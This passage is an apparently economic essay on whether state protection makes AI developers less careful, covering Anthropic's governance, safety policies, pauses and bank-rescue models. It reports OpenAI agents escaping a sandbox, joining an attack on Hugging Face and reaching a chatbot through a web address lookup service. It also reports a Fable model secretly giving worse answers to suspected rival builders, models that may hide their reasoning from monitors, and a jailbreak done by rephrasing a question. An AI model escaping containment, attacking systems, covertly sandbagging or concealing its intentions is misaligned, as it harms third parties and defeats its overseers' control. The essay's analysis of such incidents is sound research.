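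Anthropic's investors had slightly more power before the new plan, when preferred shareholders elected one of the seven directors, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Under the new plan, the founders and the trust choose the whole board.

Unequal voting rights are common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's trust is much more unusual. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 rescues. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so expecting a bailout would give them no reason to accept more risk.

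But the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management and influence the company mainly through the directors they choose, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that a board committee can also reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and put the matter to a vote of employees. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trustees are better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

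Taking power from shareholders makes a company less careful only if they would have used that power to demand care, and they might well have demanded speed instead. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, describes rogue AI as an operational risk that could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust. He also advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. An investor who weighed both concerns might press for more safety after an incident and less in a year without one.

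The founders' special share was meant to protect them from outside pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The level of care therefore depends heavily on the founders' own judgment. They have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but the pledge does not by itself make testing more attractive financially, because a founder who keeps a fifth of her shares bears a fifth as much of both the cost of a test and the loss from an accident. The pledge does give more weight to her other motives, such as fear of a catastrophe or a desire to win the race.

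Investors without votes can still refuse to provide more money. That threat is weak for now, because Anthropic has $131 billion in hand and made a profit in the first half of 2026, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. Its suppliers have more leverage than investors have, because it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. But Anthropic has spread these purchases across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, so a single supplier that objected to a model could slow the company down but probably not stop it.

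Insurers often have powers that shareholders lack. They can inspect a client, charge it more for poor safeguards or refuse to cover it. Trout thinks this could help most with catastrophes, but doubts it will happen unless governments require developers to buy the right kind of cover. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer that covered only the first few billion dollars of losses would have little reason to care about losses beyond that.

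### When a partner went to the White House

In June 2026, one of Anthropic's investors apparently helped to restrain it through the government. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the technology.

Roytburg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that press reports traced the order to Amazon. Amazon's researchers had tested Fable after its release and found that they could get it to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon took this finding to the White House, and the export control followed. Some reports added that Amazon had told Anthropic first.

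Amazon had a lot to lose. It had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and Anthropic accounted for over half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. But Amazon also develops its own AI models and sells other companies' models. Roytburg quotes an analyst who suggested that Amazon was behind in AI and would not suffer much if the leader had a setback. The public evidence is consistent with Amazon acting either as a worried investor or as an opportunistic rival.

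The seriousness of the flaw is also in dispute. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as normal in any model that can write secure code. Chris Wysopal, who signed it, said the usual remedy was to tell the company and let it fix the problem. He also objected that nothing about the government's decision was public.

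Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order, and the government lifted the controls around the start of July. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, treated the episode as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. His remarks make it harder to separate concern about the model from the government's existing dispute with the company.

The episode suggests that a partner with skilled researchers and access to the model can sometimes see a weakness that ordinary shareholders would miss. Amazon could not vote against the release, but officials could act on its report. If developers expect partners to make such reports regularly, a careless release becomes riskier for them. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order.

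However, if Anthropic was right that rival models had the same weakness, officials had singled out one company for a problem its rivals shared. A developer might then conclude that staying on good terms with Amazon and the White House would protect it better than more testing would.

### What customers pay for

Customers offer the best case for market discipline, because a business that relies on an AI model suffers directly when the model fails. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers partly by stressing how seriously it takes safety.

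*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing companies. A travel agency, for example, might use the model as a booking assistant and lose business if the assistant gave a traveller bad legal advice. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each company, and the companies decide how much further training to pay for before competing for customers.

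In the model, a company's cost of serving one more customer is

*a* + *b*/*N*^*β*,

where *N* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the additional cost from accidents, and *β* determines how quickly that cost falls as *N* grows. If *b* is $8 and *β* is one half, accidents add 80 cents per customer with 100 units of data, 40 cents with 400 and 20 cents with 1,600. Each halving takes four times as much data, so companies eventually stop buying more.

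Competition generally leads these companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its competitors. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when they move.

The developer's incentive is weaker because its safety training helps every company that uses the model, but it has to bargain for a share of the benefit. If, for simplicity, it could capture half, it would refuse to spend $10 million on training worth $15 million to its customers, because its own share would be $7.5 million. Tsoy finds that the developer may therefore spend too little even on problems that its customers care about. A legal safety minimum would raise spending, though a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

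Tsoy's model covers toxic language, unqualified advice and other errors that more training data can reduce, but Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. In the model, companies that use the AI lose reputation or face penalties when it causes accidents, so they are willing to pay for a safer one. A travel agency would pay nothing extra for an AI that was less likely to help someone build a biological weapon, because that would not reduce accidents in the agency's own bookings.

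Training a model to refuse requests for help with misconduct, one of the improvements Tsoy has in mind, could also stop some people from using the model to plan an attack. But such refusals can drive away a developer's customers. Wysopal pointed out that companies were using the models the government had flagged as dangerous to find flaws in their own software, which means they were paying for the same ability that had alarmed officials.

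## How moral hazard could be detected in developers' conduct

Researchers looking for moral hazard, like investors and customers, see little of how carefully a developer works. Suppose they learn that a developer has cut its model testing from eight weeks to five. The developer may be counting on state protection, but it may also be hurrying to match a rival, have learned that the danger is smaller than it thought, or have new software that does the same testing faster.

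These causes are hard to tell apart because they all affect how a precaution's cost to the owners compares with what it saves them in accident losses and penalties. Competition raises the cost because a delay loses customers. Reassuring evidence makes the precaution seem less useful. An expected bailout reduces the owners' loss in an accident, and expected forbearance makes a penalty for skipping the precaution less likely. Better tools lower the cost and shorten testing without making the developer less careful.

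In the first worked example, the tests cost $2 billion and were worth $3 billion to the owners. The owners would drop them if a race with a rival raised the cost to $3.5 billion, if new evidence lowered the estimated reduction in risk from 0.5 to 0.3 percentage points (making the tests worth $1.8 billion), or if, as before, they expected a rescue to save half their equity. In all three cases an outsider would see the developer stop testing but could not tell why from that alone, which economists call an identification problem.

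Unlike the other explanations, moral hazard predicts that a developer who comes to expect more protection will take less care, even if its rivals, tools and knowledge of the danger stay the same. Testing this requires a change in expected protection with a known date, and a measure of care that is comparable before and after the change.

### What outsiders can measure

| Conduct | What it might reveal | How it can mislead |
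|---|---|---|
| Testing time before release | Haste | Automated tests can be faster without being worse |
| Delay between a release and its safety report | A company that releases first and explains later | A prompt report can leave out a lot |
| Weakened commitments | Safeguards the company no longer promises | A company can drop a promise and keep the practice, or the reverse |
| Safety staff and computing power | How much the company spends on care | Spending may rise only because the models are more dangerous |
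| Incidents | Failures of care | Better monitoring finds more of them |
| Independent ratings | Differences between companies | Raters depend heavily on what companies publish |

Disclosed incidents can be a very misleading measure of moral hazard, although they seem the most direct one, because a developer may report more of them when it looks harder. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a sandbox, the sealed-off computer system where the company was testing them, and hundreds joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of them affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. Disclosures rose sharply in late summer, when OpenAI was looking harder for such incidents and monitoring its models more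 closely.

Spending on safety is nearly as ambiguous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. If that figure fell to 10 percent next year, OpenAI might have found a more efficient method or might be monitoring less. Staff numbers and departures are also hard to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four senior people in ethics and safety who had recently left OpenAI, but they might have left in protest or for better jobs.

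Changes to a safety framework are public and dated. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular use. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, accused it of quietly reducing its commitments, according to Fortune (2025), though he was glad that it had updated the document at all. Other critics objected that the framework no longer covered persuasion. But a revised framework shows only what a company has promised. OpenAI could have kept testing every fine-tuned model after the change, or could have tested few of them before it.

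Ratings summarise several of these measures and share their faults. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 because the company had replaced numerical thresholds with vaguer ones. It cut the score again a year later, to 1.7. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, notes that investors raised their valuation of the company by hundreds of billions of dollars while these grades were public. The grades may well have been right about the policy, but they could not show whether Anthropic's testing had become worse.

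A change to a safeguard can look the same whether it makes the safeguard better or weaker. When Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in 2026, it said the safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that customers had complained about refusals. If the old safeguards mostly stopped harmless questions, removing those false alarms would not make the models less safe. To tell whether the safeguards had weakened, a researcher would also need to know how many dangerous requests now get through.

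### Reading the record of 2026

Four episodes are better evidence because the companies gave reasons for what they did. Expected protection, competition and sincere caution each predict something different about these episodes.

| Episode | Expected protection predicts | Competition predicts | Sincere caution predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | It had recently come to expect more rescue or leniency | It still promises to wait where no careless rival could overtake it | It keeps its existing safeguards and discloses more |
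| Clauses that let a developer relax safeguards if a rival does | It relaxes them whatever rivals do | It relaxes them after a rival's release | It relaxes them only where the rival's model has already made the harm possible |
| OpenAI's pauses | Pauses become rarer or shorter as protection grows | Pauses end when waiting becomes expensive | Pauses last until the company has fixed the fault |
| Calls for a slower pace | Companies want rules that secure their own position | Companies want joint limits and will not slow down alone | Companies also accept checks that cost them something |

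### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment was looser than many people remembered. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the original text required a pause only implicitly and let the company revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

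Anthropic removed the promise in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to doing the latter alone. In exchange, it must now report on its models' risks every three to six months and publish safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. It must also get an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information.

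Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in the post announcing it. The first was that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had arrived before it finished. The second reason was that the federal government had done little about AI safety and gave competitiveness more priority. The third was that no company could build some of the later protections alone. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound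 by its own AI safety pauses*.

Competition explains the new text best. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that its risks are contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Waiting would not let a careless rival take the lead in either case. A developer that simply expected the state to save it would have no reason to limit its promises to these cases. However, the promises may not constrain Anthropic much, because Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is strong enough, and the first promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

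The timing also makes an expected bailout an unlikely cause. In late February, Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, so the company had less reason than most developers to expect a favour from the government.

Expected forbearance is harder to rule out, because Anthropic itself mentioned the lack of regulation. Weak regulation lowers a developer's own chance of a penalty, which is the effect that matters for moral hazard, but it also leaves rivals free to hurry, so a developer that waits loses more ground. Anthropic cited only the second effect, which reflects better on it. A law that bound its rivals but not Anthropic would help separate the two effects, since becoming more careful under such a law would suggest that Anthropic had been worried about rivals rather than taking advantage of its own freedom. The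 main state laws on frontier AI bind all the large developers, so they don't allow this comparison.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests that Anthropic loosened its policy for another reason, the rise in its value from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026. A higher valuation makes a pause more expensive, but it also gives owners more to lose if the company is ruined. If a pause costs 1 percent of the company's value and lowers the chance of ruin by 0.5 percentage points, owners will refuse it at either valuation. At $4 billion they would spend $40 million to save an expected $20 million, and at $380 billion they would spend $3.8 billion to save an expected $1.9 billion. The higher valuation matters only if a pause now costs a larger share of the company's value, as it might once investors have paid for rapid growth and suppliers have signed contracts that depend on that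 growth.

Anthropic's conduct is also partly consistent with sincere caution. Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, found that Anthropic had lowered none of its existing protections. GovAI thought it better to be honest about a limit than to make a promise nobody would keep, but warned that other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might follow it again. The essay also reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

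The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions in less than five months. One of them let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews of the risk reports and gave it a say over the reviewers, so not every revision has loosened the policy. A researcher who counted revisions, or recorded only February's, would miss this.

### Clauses about rivals

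OpenAI's 2025 framework links its requirements more explicitly to competitors' conduct. The company may adjust them if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI said it would not do so lightly and would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Anthropic's version concerns what it calls marginal risk, the danger that its own models add to the danger others have already created. If an argument about marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the risk report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its rivals' and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

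Such clauses can be reasonable for each developer but dangerous for everyone. Suppose a model without safeguards would give attackers a 2 percent chance each year of causing a disaster, and a second such model would raise that chance to 2.1 percent. Once the first is on the market, the second developer can truthfully say that its model adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk. Yet the whole 2.1 percent would disappear if both developers kept their safeguards. This reasoning doesn't depend on expecting a state rescue, so using the clause would not by itself show moral hazard.

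The clauses let a developer relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release, and the date of that release can be checked. If no rival had released anything comparable when the developer relaxed its safeguards, it could not cite competition as the reason. But a relaxation that followed a rival's release could still result indirectly from state protection. A protected developer might drop a safeguard because it expected help, and an unprotected rival might then use its own clause to drop the same safeguard.

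### OpenAI's pauses

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face. It then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. On 7 August, the company decided that one of them, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It described the cost and delay as great.

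The company also set a new rule for alarms. Its monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should stop the activity.

On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access got out again, using a service that looks up web addresses to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused its most advanced training a second time, until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later dated this pause from 20 September to 1 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 23 October that training had resumed after it tightened security and barred internet access. A researcher who took that announcement as the end of the pause would have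 measured 33 days instead of 11.

Both pauses followed bad news, and OpenAI tied the end of the second to a particular repair, as we would expect if the caution was sincere. Competition alone explains the pauses less well. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so OpenAI was accepting a delay that a close rival was not. However, neither company stopped altogether, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs.

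OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Its agents had broken into government websites, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it was losing safety researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. A company that fears penalties and resignations does not feel fully protected, so these motives are also evidence against moral hazard, but only for the period after the attack.

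Moral hazard concerns the care a company took before anything went wrong, so the monitoring gap described in OpenAI's August post is more revealing than the pauses themselves. Before July, the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. That might have been an honest mistake about where the danger lay, or managers might have considered wider monitoring and rejected it as too expensive. If they did reject it, what they expected to happen after an accident would matter a great deal, and only internal records could reveal it.

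### The calls for a slower pace

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk joined Altman in backing Amodei's September call to pace frontier AI development. Fudenberg and Koh add that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. Anthropic told City AM, in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, that it wanted a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases. "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, which could forbid rivals to agree to slow down. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed combining joint action by developers with government measures.

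These statements are weak evidence for one explanation over another. A company that feared a catastrophe would ask for joint limits, because slowing down alone might achieve nothing. A company that cared only about profit might also ask for them if it preferred a slow race to a fast one. A company seeking protection might welcome limits that kept newcomers out. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect existing firms and their profits.

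Staff at Anthropic have been more direct about motives. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of racing towards superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going. This supports competition as a cause, but it is weak evidence against expected protection, because researchers do not usually take part in board discussions of what the government might do.

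The measures companies accept at their own expense would be more informative. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy about internal progress makes pacing harder to sustain, so a developer that wanted everyone to slow down should be willing to let outsiders see its unreleased models. A request for a new rule is less convincing if the company already complies with it. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* asks California to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI had just built such a system, so the rule would cost it little and might cost its rivals a lot. But OpenAI may equally have asked for the rule because it learned from the Hugging Face attack that every developer needs such a system.

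### A before-and-after test

None of these episodes followed a clear rise in the protection that one developer could expect and its rivals could not. A researcher who wants to test for moral hazard should therefore choose a measure of care in advance, wait for such an event, and compare the change at the affected developers with the change at the others:

*Δ* = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*U*₂ − *U*₁),

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the average care of the affected developers before and after the event, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the same averages for the unaffected ones. If affected developers cut their testing from 50 days to 38 and the others cut theirs from 48 to 44, then *Δ* is −8 days. Subtracting the others' change removes whatever influenced everyone, such as faster testing software.

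The researcher needs an event that changes expected state protection for some developers but not others. A refusal to rescue any AI company, like David Sacks's in November 2025, is useless here because it affects every developer. A government stake in OpenAI alone would be much better, though the researcher would have to measure changes from when OpenAI first thought a stake was likely, which could be long before any deal. An event like the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is harder to use because the company also lost customers, which alone would have changed its behaviour.

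Even a perfect event would leave very few developers to compare. Suppose one of six developers gains protection and then shows the largest fall in testing. If protection had no effect, each developer would be equally likely to show the largest fall, so this result would occur by chance one time in six. With one affected developer out of six, this probability, called a permutation *p*-value, can't be lower than 1/6, or about 17 percent, while researchers conventionally want 5 percent or less.

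With three affected developers, there are 20 ways to choose three out of six, so the lowest possible value is 1/20, or exactly 5 percent. Reaching it requires every affected developer to cut its testing by more than every unaffected one. Here are two invented sets of results, in days:

| | Change at the three affected developers | Change at the three others | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | −12, −9, −7 | −4, −1, +2 | 1/20 |
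| Second case | −12, −9, −7 | −8, −1, +2 | 2/20 |

In the second case, one unaffected developer cut its testing by eight days for unrelated reasons, and the result is no longer significant by the usual standard. If the researcher did not specify the direction of the effect beforehand, so that a large rise in testing would also have counted, the lowest possible p-value with three affected developers doubles to 2/20.

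Studying more releases from each developer would make each average more reliable, but it would not lower these limits, because there would still be only six developers. Studying more events would lower them. If two unrelated events each gave protection to one of the six developers, and the affected developer showed the largest fall both times, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1/36, or just under 3 percent.

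A result that is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level can still be useful. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that protection makes developers noticeably less careful. She expects the protected developer to show the largest fall half the time if protection has this effect, and one time in six if it doesn't. Seeing that result should raise her estimate to about 43 percent, which is not conclusive but might justify asking for the company's records.

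The researcher could also compare different precautions within the same company. An expected bailout should weaken precautions against accidents that are large but survivable, such as a major cyberattack. It should have much less effect on checks for false statements, which customers notice. Competition would more likely lead a company to cut the tests that most delay release. If a newly protected developer cut only its cyberattack tests, and other tests delayed release more, competition would be a poor explanation. The researcher would also have to check whether new evidence about cyberattacks had prompted the cut.

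The weakest point of the design is its use of rivals as the comparison group. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel found that the competitors of protected banks took more risk. If a protected developer's rivals also became less careful, subtracting the change in their conduct from the change in the developer's would hide some or all of the effect. A partial remedy is to compare the developer's closest rivals with developers that hardly compete with it.

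### Records that would help

The most useful records would be dated release decisions that show how much testing the safety staff requested, how much managers approved, and why. If the gap between requested and approved testing widened after a company gained protection, it would be harder to attribute the change to competition or better tools, since these could have led the staff to request less testing too. Safety budgets would show whether the company had moved people and computing power to other work. Board papers might show whether anyone had discussed a rescue or the chance that a regulator would step in.

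Some of these records should already exist. Under its policy, Anthropic shares the full risk reports with its board, its trust and much of its staff, and updates the board quarterly on any complaints that it has not followed the policy. It also plans to collect logs of all its critical development work in one place. Its yearly outside review is less useful here, because the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

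OpenAI's alarm rule could provide an unusually clear measure of care under pressure. Its logs should record when each serious alert arrived, whether staff ruled out a real problem within 30 minutes, and whether they stopped the activity if they could not. A researcher could calculate the share of unresolved alerts after which work continued, and compare that share before and after an event that changed expectations of state protection.

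Companies have little reason to publish any of this, so somebody would have to compel them. Congressional committees and the Federal Trade Commission can subpoena documents, and the FTC has already demanded some from Anthropic and OpenAI. A court can order a company to hand over records in a lawsuit, though usually after harm has occurred. European and Californian law reaches further in some ways. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both, covers the models it releases and, in some cases, models it uses only internally.

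Managers who expect investigators to read their papers may stop writing down their reasons. A memo stating that the government would have to save the company would be strong evidence of moral hazard, but the absence of one would prove little. Automatic computer logs are harder to alter, and investigators could request several years of them to see how the company behaved before it expected an investigation.

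### When the measures improve and the risk does not

Once officials or investors reward a measure, a company has a reason to raise its score even if the underlying safety does not improve. American banks' capital ratios improved after their rescue while their assets became riskier. A developer could similarly move researchers from testing its internal models to writing its safety reports. It would finish the reports sooner and its rating might rise, but it would test the internal models, which outsiders cannot see, less thoroughly.

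Outside scrutiny of a developer depends heavily on what the company discloses, as Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the 319-page document accompanying the model disclosed a safeguard that users could not see. If the model judged that someone was using it to build a rival frontier system, it would deliberately give worse answers without telling them. Researchers found the paragraph within hours, and about a day later Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. The researchers could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard. The essay concludes that the market rewards visible safety measures but cannot reward restraint in training decisions that outsiders don't know about.

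Automatic monitoring can fail in the same way. OpenAI's system relies partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others showing that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. If some learned to do so anyway, alerts would fall and OpenAI would look safer.

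Outsiders can make this harder by running their own model tests, which the developer has not seen, and by choosing at random which training runs to inspect. Both require access, which so far has depended largely on the developers' consent. City AM cites a *Financial Times* report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, did not get to examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

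## Keeping rescue uncertain

Developers disclose so little that a government may have to act against moral hazard before anyone has measured it. One remedy that needs no new law is for the government to keep its power to rescue a developer but refuse to say whether it would use it. Central banks have long taken this approach with commercial banks, a policy known as constructive ambiguity.

In his lecture *The pursuit of financial stability* (1993), Eddie George, then governor of the Bank of England, said that when deciding on support, "we take care not to be predictable". A bank's size mattered but did not guarantee support. The Bank of England usually kept its support secret until the danger had passed, partly because people would otherwise wonder how far it would go.

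The Bank of England's conduct in 1991 was hard to predict. Early in the year, three small banks, Chancery, Edington and Authority, closed after heavy loan losses. The Bank did not rescue them because it saw no clear evidence of wider trouble. Later that year, after a larger bank, BCCI, had closed and funding had tightened, the Bank supported another institution that had run short of cash, along with a few others.

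In its 1997 report *Financial Stability*, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, similarly advised authorities not to commit to a rescue in advance. It said they should stay free to decide whether, when and on what terms to help.

### How low the odds must be

In the first worked example, $2 billion of tests lowered the probability of a ruinous accident by 0.5 percentage points. Let *q* be the chance, in the owners' minds, that the state would save half of their $600 billion of equity. The tests are then worth

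0.005 × [(1 − *q*) × $600 billion + *q* × $300 billion] = $3 billion − *q* × $1.5 billion

to them, which gives the threshold mentioned earlier: they pay for the tests only if *q* is below two thirds. Ambiguity makes them more careful if it brings *q* down from, say, 90 percent to 50 percent. A fall from 50 percent to 20 percent would change nothing for these tests, though it could save a more expensive precaution.

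Vagueness about rescue does not by itself change how owners act if they are indifferent to risk. An owner who thinks the chance of rescue is equally likely to be 30 or 90 percent will act as if it were 60 percent. If officials would rescue the developer half the time, but their silence led its owners to guess 80 percent, the officials would do better to publish their policy.

Silence also leaves each developer to guess the chance of rescue for itself. Suppose five similar developers guess 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80 percent. The average is 52 percent, well below the threshold, but the fifth developer still skips the tests, and one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

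### Rescuing some firms and not others

Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, weighed the costs and benefits of bank rescues to see whether keeping them uncertain could be justified. A rescue spares the economy the damage of a bankruptcy, but it also gives uninsured lenders free insurance, so it costs more when a bank has more uninsured debt.

A central bank that cannot commit to a policy will rescue a bank whenever the benefits exceed the costs at that moment. Banks foresee this and choose their funding to take full advantage of it. If the central bank can commit, its best policy toward many banks is a mixed strategy of rescuing them with a fixed probability. In the basic model, only banks with little enough uninsured debt qualify for rescue, and some of those still get no help. This condition can reverse when uninsured lenders monitor a bank well,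 because their lending then disciplines the bank. Freixas finds that the best policy is always to rescue banks whose failure would do too much damage.

The worked example shows that a mixed strategy can do better than either extreme. Suppose the yearly chance of an accident is 1 percent with the tests and 1.5 percent without them. An accident does $1,000 billion of harm, and the developer's collapse would cost the public another $100 billion in lost services unless the state rescued it.

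| Policy | Cost of tests | Expected harm from an accident | Expected cost of a collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rescue | $2 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $13 billion |
| Rescue 60% of the time | $2 billion | $10 billion | $0.4 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Always rescue | None | $15 billion | None | $15 billion |

With a 60 percent chance of rescue, the developer still runs the tests, and the public often avoids the cost of a collapse. If a collapse would cost more than $900 billion, always rescuing the developer would be cheapest, even though the developer would then skip the tests.

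The policy in the middle row has a commitment problem, because once the accident has happened, a rescue saves the public $100 billion. Goodfriend and Lacker (1999), in *Limited Commitment and Central Bank Lending*, compare the policy to spinning a roulette wheel before each decision. A central bank would have to obey the wheel even when the result was to allow a dangerous failure, and they expect it would ignore the wheel. Eijffinger and Nijskens, in *A Dynamic Analysis of Bank Bailouts and Constructive Ambiguity*, recommend a mixed strategy of this kind, but they assume that the rescuer can commit to it.

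### When the government does not know either

Nosal and Ordoñez's *Uncertainty as Commitment* (2013; journal version 2016) describes a kind of uncertainty about rescue that requires no promise from the government. When a first bank gets into trouble, the government often cannot tell whether others will follow. A healthy bank can buy the troubled one if the problem is confined to it, but if every bank is affected, there is no buyer and only the state can help. The government can learn which is the case by waiting.

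Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that every bank is affected, *x* the benefit to society of a state rescue, and *y* the larger benefit of a private takeover. In a simple version of the model, waiting gains *y* − *x* if the trouble is confined to one bank and loses *x* if it is not. The government therefore waits when (1 − *p*)(*y* − *x*) is greater than *px*, which simplifies to

*p* < 1 − *x*/*y*.

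If a rescue were worth $6 billion and a takeover $10 billion, it would wait as long as *p* was below 40 percent.

If the government waits, the first bank to fail in a general crisis gets no help and the second is rescued. Two banks with equal cash reserves each have an even chance of failing first. A bank with slightly more cash than its rival is sure not to fail first, so each tries to hold a little more than the other, until both have enough to survive without help. Nosal and Ordoñez call this strategic restraint. It produces the same result as a believable promise of no bailouts, although everyone knows that the government will rescue the second bank. Rescues in their model save shareholders, so the model is more relevant to AI developers than those in which only lenders gain.

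The effect weakens if luck partly determines which bank fails first, and disappears if luck matters enough. Having more banks strengthens it, because a buyer is easier to find and the government has more to learn by waiting. One very large bank can eliminate the effect, because no rival could afford to buy that bank and the government would save it even if it failed first. The large bank therefore has no reason to be careful, and a smaller bank need only be slightly more careful than the large one.

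### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

American officials rescued one investment bank in 2008 and then let another fail. According to INET's *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2018), contemporary estimates suggested that Bear Stearns had as little as 3 percent of capital to absorb losses. On 14 March the Federal Reserve made it an emergency loan through a larger bank, JPMorgan Chase, and then helped JPMorgan buy it. Six months later Lehman Brothers went bankrupt without help.

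Hett and Schmidt describe the Lehman decision as largely an attempt to restore market discipline, but Nosal and Ordoñez stress that officials did not know how far the trouble extended and hoped that another company would take Lehman over.

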